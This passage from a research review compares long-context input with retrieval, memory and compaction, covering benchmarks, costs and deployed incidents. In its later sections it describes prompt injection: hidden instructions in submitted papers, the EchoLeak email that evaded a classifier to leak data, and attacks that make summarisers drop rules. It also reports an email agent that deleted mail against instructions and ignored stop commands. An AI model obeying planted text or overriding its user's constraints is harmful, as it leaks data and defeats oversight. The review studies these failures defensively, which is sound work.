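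But adding more essays also added more passages on the same subject as the question. Chroma chose a question about writing advice because Paul Graham's essays often discuss writing, and it wrote the needles to blend in. Chroma checked that none of the passages answered the question, but the hard distractors that Gao and colleagues used didn't contain the answer either, and they greatly harmed performance.

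For the distractor test, the researchers used a closely worded needle with zero, one or four distractors. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. Reporting no answer is much less dangerous, because an employee who hears that the assistant found no hotel limit will look it up herself.

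In the haystack-order test, models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma had expected the needle to be harder to spot once the essays no longer made sense, and has no explanation for the result. If the effect is general, benchmarks that use random sentences as filler overstate how well models would do on real documents, which are mostly coherent.

In the repeated-word test, the model had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", many times, with a single variant, such as "apples", somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the text grew from 25 words to 10,000. Some outputs were unrelated to the text. At 5,000 words, for example, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Because the output was as long as the input, errors could come from trouble reading a long text or trouble writing one. The test therefore has little bearing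 on questions with short answers, such as "€180, clause 7".

Gao and colleagues, Liu, and Repantis and colleagues have since confirmed the distractor result. NoLiMa, released a few months before Chroma's report, had already shown that models do worse on long inputs when the question and the evidence share no words.

Chroma's broader claim, that accuracy falls as input grows even when the task stays simple, has held up less well. Liu, and separately Gao and colleagues, tested models that lost little or no accuracy when the added text was neutral filler. Astra's perfect score at 256K–512K is further evidence against a universal decline, although it comes from a different task. Chroma also found that the needle's position made no notable difference, but Kate and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that position had large effects in harder tasks. None of these teams repeated Chroma's shuffling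 or word-copying tests.

### What a high score leaves open

RULER, NoLiMa, MRCR v2, GraphWalks and Oolong don't test whether a model obeys an instruction planted by an outsider, or whom it obeys when the developer and the user disagree. They don't test real contradictions either. MRCR v2 comes closest, because the same request has eight different replies, but the question specifies which reply to reproduce. If an employee asks for the hotel limit and her folder contains several, the model has to work out which policy is in force.

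One of Chroma's other datasets, LongMemEval, does cover outdated statements. It consists of long chat histories, and some of its questions concern a fact that the user later updated. Models generally did better on these than on questions about dates or questions that combined several conversations. This is mildly encouraging, but it is much clearer which statement is current when a user reports a change of address than when two undated policies from different departments conflict.

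A model with perfect retrieval would find clause 7 among the 300 documents, but it would also find the €140 limit, the withdrawn memo about dollars and the request for card details. Its answer would then depend on which of these it treated as authoritative. Better retrieval could even make an injected instruction more dangerous, because a model has to notice the instruction to follow it.

Good retrieval and poor resistance to attack can certainly occur together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on MRCR v2 at 256K–512K. Yet most of the impersonation attacks in LongPIBench succeeded against GPT-5.6, with much shorter documents. (The two tests may have used different versions of the model.)

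Newer models may also be improving on these other failures, but the evidence has to come from other tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resists injected instructions better than Opus 4.8 in programming, computer use and web browsing, based on attacks it ran separately from ProgramBench. OpenAI claims Astra is better than earlier models at keeping to a user's original constraints when new requests arrive, but its launch post gives no score for this.

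## Trials of full input against selected input

Selected input can beat the full input only if the selection program keeps the evidence. Arjmandi shortened the same samples in two ways, and the comparison shows how much the result depends on keeping it.

### Two ways of cutting the same text

One method dropped the middle of each input, and the other cut only irrelevant prose. The table gives the share of BABILong questions that each model answered correctly, first with the whole input and then with a quarter of it. (Each method had its own run on the whole input, so the starting scores differ slightly.)

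| Model | Middle removed | Share of the score lost | Only irrelevant prose removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 70% | 0.196 → 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 → 0.158 | 53% | 0.325 → 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 → 0.283 | 60% | 0.725 → 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 → 0.308 | 67% | 0.933 → 0.950 |

Removing the middle lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.613 and Haiku's by only 0.138. This doesn't necessarily mean that the strongest model depended most on a long input, because Haiku's score was low to begin with. All four models lost between half and three quarters of their starting scores, which is what one would expect if the cut had simply made most of the questions unanswerable.

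The cut left all the facts in fewer than 1% of the samples, but a larger share of the questions remained answerable because a question usually depends on only some of the facts. A quarter of the samples contained no irrelevant prose, so the cut could remove only facts. On the simplest of these, Opus's score fell from 100% to 40%, although the input was already very short. The first method therefore measures how often a blind cut removes the evidence, and is almost no use for judging how well a model handles length.

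Removing only irrelevant prose raised Haiku's score by 0.083 and Sonnet's by 0.104, while Opus and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as before. Arjmandi attributes the lack of improvement to a ceiling effect, which fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus, since Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On one of the harder tasks, Opus scored 90% without irrelevant prose and 40% with 32,000 tokens of it. When three quarters of the input was removed, it scored 35%. Each of these percentages is based on only 20 samples, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that partial filtering recovers little of the lost performance.

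Careful removal can also lower scores. On MRCR v2, where the model must reproduce one of several replies to identical requests, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112 even though the program had kept all of those requests and replies. Arjmandi suspects that the deleted turns supplied some context. The test had 50 samples, and the true loss could plausibly be between 0.045 and 0.193. Removing the middle of the input lowered Sonnet's score far more, by 0.655.

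### How good a selector has to be

Arjmandi's second method could find the evidence because the structure of each dataset gives it away. A search program working on a shared drive has to guess. Let *q* be the chance that it keeps the evidence, *S* the model's accuracy on the short input when the evidence is there, and *F* its accuracy on the full input. If the model always fails without the evidence, selection wins when

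*q* × *S* > *F*, or *q* > *F*/*S*

If a model's accuracy is 0.95 on the short input and 0.80 on the full input, the selector must keep the evidence at least 84% of the time to break even. That threshold rises to 98% if the model scores 0.93 on the full input, so a stronger model needs a better selector. The BABILong scores give break-even points of 70% for Haiku, 76% for Sonnet, 99% for Opus and 98% for GPT-5.5.

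The rule is slightly too strict, because a model sometimes answers correctly without the evidence, from partial evidence, background knowledge or luck. If it does so in a share *G* of cases, the condition becomes

*q* > (*F* − *G*)/(*S* − *G*)

When *G* is 0.30, the first threshold falls from 84% to 77% and the second from 98% to 97%. Lucky guesses therefore hardly reduce the threshold for a selector used with a strong model.

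Few real selectors meet such a threshold. *Leto* (2026) presents a memory system, which stores parts of past conversations and retrieves them when a question comes in. On LongMemEval, a test of long chat histories, it found 95% of the evidence, while the other memory systems compared found at most 79%. If accuracy on short input were 0.95, selection at those rates would beat full input only if full-input accuracy were below 0.91 and 0.75, respectively. These limits may be too high, because if the rates are averages of the share of evidence found, the chance of keeping everything a question needs is lower. *Leto*'s system answered only 73% of the questions correctly, so missing evidence wasn't its main problem.

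### When someone has already found the evidence

Chroma tested the case in which the selector never fails. For 306 LongMemEval questions, it gave each model either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or a focused prompt of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. It identified those parts using the dataset's labels and some manual corrections.

Every model did better on the focused prompts. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer when the full history left them uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was asked how many days separated a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. It replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Letting models reason first raised scores on both kinds of prompt but did not close the gap.

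*MemOps* (2026) found much the same with newer models such as GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They generally did best when they received only the evidence and the text next to it.

A 300-token prompt that people have checked shows the most that selection could gain, but it still leaves some errors. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the LongMemEval evidence, without the rest of the history, and the model still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judge models from two companies agreed that 16 of the failed answers relied on outdated or incomplete facts. Human reviewers tended to put fewer errors in that category.

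### Retrieval against the full text

Comparisons of retrieval with full input go back several years. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), early comparisons found that full input could be more accurate and retrieval much cheaper. A mixed system, which searched first and read the full text only when the search wasn't enough, was nearly as accurate as full input. The survey *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that full input suits evidence spread evenly over many documents, and that retrieval suits sparse evidence if the search is accurate.

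Two 2026 studies reached opposite results on LongMemEval. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared full histories of about 100,000 tokens with Mem0, a memory system that turns a conversation into short facts and retrieves the 20 closest to the question. GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the retrieved facts. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four open models scored 19% to 38% with the full history and 42% to 58% with a hybrid selection method.

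The break-even rule largely explains the difference. A selector that keeps the evidence two thirds of the time is a poor substitute for the whole history when a model can read it with 82% accuracy, but helps a lot when the model manages only 30%. The selectors also differed, and the best one depended on the model. With only the recent part of the history, Mistral scored 66% and LLaMA 8%.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, asked 1,124 questions about 103 novels. They either gave the model the whole book, ran one search that returned three passages of 512 tokens, or let the model search up to eight times. Three of the models with million-token windows scored as follows:

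| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

With passages from a single search, all the models in the study scored between 43% and 53%, so the quality of the passages mattered more than the quality of the model reading them. The choice of model made a difference of 30 points when the input was the whole novel. However, the single search was a weak baseline because it supplied only three short passages, less than 1% of a typical novel in the set.

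Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% with repeated searches but 13.9% with whole novels, because Guancheng Du and colleagues counted every novel that exceeded its 200,000-token window as a failure. Among novels that fit, using the whole text scored on average 10.9 points higher than one search and 4.4 points higher than repeated searches.

Retrieval is also less accurate on longer texts. When the researchers added longer novels to those under 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by 6.8 points with one search, 5.5 with repeated searches and 6.3 with the whole text. Both the search program and the model face more look-alike passages in a bigger collection.

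Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, compared full input with retrieval from the same 11 scientific papers, using five more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Full input beat the best version of retrieval for all five, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That amounts to between two and five of the 38 answerable questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Three open models showed the same pattern on a larger set of 200 questions.

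The questions in this test identified a paper by its author or by a few words of its title, and a paragraph cut out of the paper contains neither. When the researchers restored the title, abstract and section structure around the retrieved paragraphs, four of the five models improved. The same problem could arise with the travel policies, where a passage that reads "maximum €150 a night" looks like an answer once it has lost the heading "Contractors". A model also needs dates and headings to settle a contradiction, so a search program that strips them can leave the model guessing.

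### Questions that need several passages, or all of them

Selection is harder when an answer depends on more than one passage. If a search program finds each of three facts 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three only 73% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often search found the needed facts for questions that combined two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best-matching passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions and all of them for 19%.

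With those ten passages, GPT-5 correctly answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions, compared with 86% when it received a long input. The comparison favours the long input, which always contained the right articles along with 20 others, while the search program had to find them among 609. GPT-5's 60% is far above 19%, so it must have answered many questions without all the evidence. For questions like these, *G* in the break-even rule is therefore far from zero.

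Retrieving more passages can make up for a weak search, but it makes the selected input longer. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, retrieving everything needed to answer a two-step question took about 1,900 characters from a 10,000-character text and more than 200,000 from a million-character text.

Selecting part of the input doesn't work when the answer depends on every item. Suppose the employee's manager asks whether more of the 300 documents give hotel limits in euros or in dollars. A search program that returns the ten best matches can't answer that, however well it ranks them. The company could split the folder, have the model count the euro and dollar documents in each part, and add up the results, but the model would still have to read all 300 documents.

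Arjmandi's results for Oolong, the counting benchmark, are easy to misread on this point. The scores barely changed when three quarters of the items were gone, because Arjmandi compared each answer with the correct result for the items that remained. After the middle was removed, that result matched the result for the full set in 73% of samples. A model that counted the remaining items perfectly would therefore have been wrong about the full set in more than a quarter of cases. (A few mismatches have another cause, since the two results agreed in only 94% of samples even with nothing removed.)

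*MINTEval* (2026) reports a similar result. One of the memory systems it tested, which uses a specially trained model to read, did better on questions about a single item than on questions that combined several, especially counting questions. On single-item questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored over 80% when given the full text, far higher than the retrieval and memory systems.

### When a summary drops the rule

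In a long session, compaction selects the input, and its summary may leave out an instruction that still applies. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often that happens and what the model does next.

Each test session contained a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that would break the rule if carried out. In some runs the model received the whole history, and in others it received a summary of the older messages. A program checked whether the model's final action had the forbidden effect. The main experiment covered nine rules, seven models and 1,323 sessions, including runs with attacks and defences.

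No model broke a rule when it had the whole history. After a single compaction, the models broke one in 30% of sessions. GLM-5.1 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did in 59%. Without any rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, since most requests were ordinary ones that only a company policy would prohibit.

The violations came almost entirely from deletion of the rule. The violation rate was 0% when a judge model found the rule still present in the compacted text and 38% when the rule was missing. Chen also edited the summary for GLM-5.1. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of sessions, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced the rate to 0%.

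To rule out length as the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, and the model broke no rules. That is convincing for this model at this length, but it doesn't show that the model would follow a rule in a history of several hundred thousand tokens. Gamage found that some rules lose their effect while still in the input, so a company may have to choose between a long history in which the model neglects a rule and a short one that no longer contains the rule.

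Several details of the design affect how often the rule disappears:

- **The summariser.** GLM-5.1's summaries kept violations between 7% and 13% whichever model acted on them. When GLM-5.1 worked from a summary by DeepSeek, its own rate was 53%.
- **The length of the summary.** As the limit shrank from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30% may overstate the risk with a roomier one.
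- **The kind of rule.** Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned many of those in training and don't need the reminder.
- **The place of the rule.** Violations did not rise at all when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user's message and by 33 when it came from a tool.

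A developer's instruction to name the clause would therefore stay in the system prompt, but the employee's own request never to share her booking details might be lost. The method of shortening also matters. Keeping only recent messages gave a violation rate of 38%, while keeping the beginning and the end gave 0%, because the rule came at the beginning. The same method removed the evidence in BABILong, which is a good reason not to judge any method by one kind of content.

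The remedy, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is to store the rule separately and put it back word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and cut violations to 0% in all seven models. In a separate test, three models still carried out 99% of permitted actions, so the pinned rule didn't make them refuse everything.

Pinning works only if the software can recognise a rule and quote it. It also doesn't establish who may withdraw a rule. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the pinned rule, violations rose to 17%. Adding a note that only the operator could change the rule reduced this to 10%. Outsiders can also plant text that makes a summariser omit a rule, and versions of this attack worked even on models that had resisted a simpler version.

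### How selection affects each of the five failures

In the hotel case, selection could help or hurt with every failure:

| Failure | Selection helps if it | Selection hurts if it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the evidence | removes the contractors' policy | removes clause 7 |
| Following the wrong side of a conflict | removes the 2024 policy | keeps the 2024 policy and removes the current one |
| Being swayed by order | leaves too few documents for one to get lost in the middle | puts the closest match in a favoured position, even if it is outdated |
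| Losing track of the instruction that applies | removes the withdrawn memo about dollars | removes a request the employee made earlier |
| Obeying an injected instruction | removes the booking site's email | keeps the email because it concerns hotels in Vienna |

Omitting one side of a contradiction is probably the hardest of these errors to notice, because nothing left in the input conflicts with the answer. In an example from Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, a user said they went to yoga twice a week and later said it was three times. Mem0 retrieved the older statement without the update and answered "twice a week", while the model with the full history answered correctly.

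Giving a model the full input does not guarantee a correct answer either. Fan and colleagues built a test in which facts change over many sessions and simple shortcuts, such as trusting the latest mention, give the wrong answer. With the whole conversation as input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current value only 15% of the time, although the conversations were no longer than about 15,000 tokens. The researchers then added a record of which statements later ones had replaced, which raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six retrieval and memory systems. They also tested adding other text of equal length and cost, and found that the record itself accounted for 15 to 32 of those points. For a company, marking the 2024 policy as replaced may therefore help more than changing the amount of text.

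Order effects should shrink with fewer documents but won't vanish, since earlier experiments found them with only two short paragraphs. Selection may do more to help models follow simple formatting instructions. When Guancheng Du and colleagues gave models whole novels, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to put the answer in the required box.

Including fewer documents reduces exposure to injected instructions, but the earlier calculation assumed that every document was equally likely to be hostile. A program that picked 10 of the 300 documents at random would include the booking site's email about 3% of the time. A search for "hotel Vienna", however, could rank that email near the top every time, and an outsider who knows what employees ask can write it to match their questions. The attacks on the MINE filter showed that relevance is a poor test of whether a document is trustworthy.

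### Cost and delay

Selection saves money mainly when users ask many questions about the same material. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the cost for a history of about 100,000 tokens at GPT-5-mini's prices. A memory system that extracts facts from the history costs about 4.4 cents to set up and 0.13 cents per question. With the full history, the first question costs 2.65 cents and each later one about 0.36 cents, because the provider discounts repeated input by 90%. The memory system becomes cheaper at about the tenth question. After 20 questions, it has cost 7.0 cents, compared with 9.5 cents for the full history, but at the accuracy they measured on LongMemEval, it would also have answered about seven more of those questions wrong.

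The amounts are larger with a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra. At its list prices, sending the 300-document folder costs about $12, and a 90% discount on repeated input would cut that to about $1.20 for each later question. Such discounts apply only if the input starts with the same text as before and the provider still has that text stored, so a company that reorders the folder for every question pays full price each time.

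Long inputs also take longer to process. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of assistants that look up information about buildings, tasks with the full message history used 167,000 tokens and took 215 seconds on average. Mem0's developers claim their system cuts the response time of the slowest 5% of requests by 91% compared with full input, though they measured this on conversations of only about 16,000 tokens.

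## Observations of deployed systems

Reports confirm that models in real use obey planted instructions and lose track of legitimate ones. They don't show how often this happens or whether it happens more in longer inputs. The closest thing to a comparison of lengths is the case of an email agent whose context window was too small to hold the text, so it lost an instruction to ask before deleting anything.

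### Instructions hidden in papers under review

In July 2025, Nature's *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* reported 18 preprints containing hidden messages, usually in white text and sometimes in tiny type, that asked AI reviewers for a favourable review. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*, one co-author defended the messages as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The presence of a hidden message does not show that a model obeyed it.

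Better evidence came from the organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, who hid their own instructions in submitted papers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each submission, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added invisible text to the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review. They then checked the reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models. They found that 506 reviewers had broken this agreement in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A person verified each violation, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

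In hundreds of cases, then, a model in ordinary use followed an instruction planted in a document. This doesn't give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers gave the PDF to a model and either didn't get the phrases or deleted them. In the organisers' own tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, broadly in line with the rates that Yupei Liu and colleagues measured on full papers. A model may also follow a harmless request to use two stock phrases more readily than an order to change its rating.

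The conference had no short versions of the papers for comparison, so the result can't show whether length mattered. Even comparing long submissions with short ones could mislead, since reviewers may be more tempted to use a chatbot for a long paper.

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used the same trick later in 2026, but its organisers declined to discuss the details. One reviewer told The Transmitter that he had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

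### One email among private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's emails and documents and passing what it finds to a model. Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider exploit this with a single email. Once Copilot had retrieved the email alongside private data, instructions in the email could make the model leak that data without the victim clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers told Microsoft in January 2025 and published their findings in June, after Microsoft had finished its patch in May.

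The attack worked on a commercial product, and Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that it got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. But it is not known to have caused harm. Microsoft says no attacker obtained user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes EchoLeak to a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Input length doesn't explain the vulnerability, because one hostile email and one confidential file would be enough, and a search program can bring those together in a very short input.

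### An instruction lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, said that an agent program called OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. Willison quotes her as saying that this instruction had worked on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

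Length was probably part of the cause, since a similar request had worked on a small inbox. The failure fits Chen's experimental finding that summaries often drop rules given in a user's message. But the harm came from shortening the history, so the case supports a larger context window. If the window had been large enough for the whole inbox, the software would not have needed to summarise at that point, though the model might still not have followed the instruction.

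Compaction doesn't easily explain everything that happened. A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it kept issuing commands. Those messages were new, so a summary of older text should not have removed them. The software may not have passed them to the model while it was busy. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also said that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand but might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* still says the incident "reportedly" happened.

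Most compactions seem to cause no such trouble. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed the logs of a four-hour workshop in which people used Claude Code, mostly with a million-token window available. The software compacted the history 71 times, for 32 of the 37 active participants. Of the 101 failures in the logs, only one was a loss of context after compaction, while 13 involved reaching the context limit. This is reassuring, but a forgotten rule would appear in the logs only if something later in the session depended on it.

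### What the logs of coding agents record

The best records of long sessions come from programmers who publish their exchanges with coding agents. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. They kept 16,118 episodes and had the model assign causes to each.

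Context loss, where the agent failed to carry forward an earlier decision or constraint, was a cause in 4.3% of episodes. In 36.5%, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and in another 26.9%, the cause was unclear from the log. If a model neglects a rule because it is 200,000 tokens back, a judge reading the log could reasonably choose any of these three categories, so the 4.3% figure is a poor estimate of the harm done by long histories. GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time.

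The study also compared agents built into a code editor with agents that run from the command line, where sessions tend to be longer. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it, so it is approximate.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of messages from the developer | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per 100 messages | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Share of episodes that broke an explicit constraint | 32% | 49% |
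| Broken constraints per 100 messages | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Broken constraints made up a larger share of the problems in the longer sessions but were rarer per message. Neither figure is strong evidence about whether agents lose track of rules as sessions get longer. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also used different agents for different work, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. The study also counts only errors that someone complained about, and a developer who delegates a whole job may check fewer of the steps.

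The method could hide an effect of session length. To keep the transcripts manageable, the researchers cut long agent turns to 5,000 characters in short sessions and to as little as 500 in very long ones. GPT-5.4 then read each session as a whole to find the episodes, a task that might get harder as sessions get longer. Human checks on 30 sessions suggested that it caught most episodes, but the sample was too small to show whether it missed more in the longest sessions.

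Episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the models changed in many ways besides window size.

Other records have similar limits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, but this figure pools sessions of every length. An earlier release of its data supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions, so the two studies aren't independent. The review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) draws on 96 sources about sessions that lose direction, including an interview with a developer whose agent kept forgetting earlier instructions. It concludes that the evidence shows that these problems occur, "not how often within a session or under which conditions".

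### Why long sessions contain more failures

Longer sessions would fail more often even if length itself did no harm, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Harder tasks also take more steps, so a simple comparison of long and short sessions partly compares hard tasks with easy ones.

The clearest demonstration uses benchmark runs rather than real users. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed ones.

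This doesn't mean that longer runs help, because better agents read more code before editing and test more afterwards, which takes more steps. Comparing one agent's runs across tasks confounds length with task difficulty, and comparing different agents' runs on one task confounds it with ability. Avoiding both problems would require the same agent to attempt the same task many times, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each agent on each task.

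Failure can also lengthen the context. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), failed runs on a test of general assistants ended with more text in the context than successful ones, as error messages and failed edits piled up in the history. For one Qwen configuration, failed runs ended with 64,700 tokens and successful runs with 45,600. The opposite held for one Gemma configuration on a programming test, with 72,300 tokens in failed runs and 82,200 in successful ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that coding failures typically begin within the first few steps and stay hidden until it is too late to recover, so the long history in such a run comes after the mistake.

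*Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined only failed runs in which the agent's edits were at fault. The share in which the agent's work became incoherent rose from 22% in the shortest quarter of runs to 64% in the longest. One type of incoherence, in which the agent wrote a correct fix and then spoiled it, stayed at 10% to 11% regardless of run length. The other incoherent runs may have been longer because the agent was already struggling.

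*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the text and the number of steps separately in a controlled experiment. It gave agents tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps with an ordinary, padded or compressed history. Each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the ordinary history, 0.67 with padding and 0.50 with compression. Padding lowered success at every number of steps but didn't make the decline steeper, so most of the decline in these tasks came from having more steps to get right. Compressing the history made the decline steeper.

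Logs that record only the percentage of the window in use can mislead too. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) tested agents on reverse-engineering compiled software and found that failing agents had filled at most 14.1% of their windows on average. A full window was therefore not the usual cause of failure, but length could still have contributed, because even 6% of a million-token window is 60,000 tokens. That is about twice the length at which essays greatly worsened the performance of two small models in the padding experiments.

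*AgentLogs* (2026), a public collection with over 28 million tool calls from May 2025 to September 2026, may provide better data. Nearly all its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent, which makes it easier to hold the agent constant. But a session's initial instructions and other starting text are often missing from the session record and hard to extract from the log.

### What developers tell their customers

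The companies that run the models see far more long inputs than any outside researcher, but publish little about what they observe. Their advice to customers is indirect evidence of what goes wrong.

In a September 2025 article on context engineering, Anthropic told developers to treat context as a finite resource and find the smallest set of useful tokens sufficient for the task. In its prompting guide, the company recommends putting long documents at the top and the question and instructions below them, and claims that a question at the end can improve answers by up to 30% in its tests. In its 2025 Gemini documentation, Google also advised usually putting the question after a long context. In its April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI recommended giving instructions both before and after the long text, but found that instructions given only once work better before it.

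Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about where a single set of instructions should go. Both could be right about their own models, since the experiments on order also found that opposite orders worked better for different models. None of the three companies published enough about its tests for outsiders to check the advice, and all three have since replaced the models they had then. For the travel assistant, OpenAI's advice would mean following the 300 documents with a repeat of the request to name the clause, and Anthropic's would mean first asking whether the assistant needs all 300.
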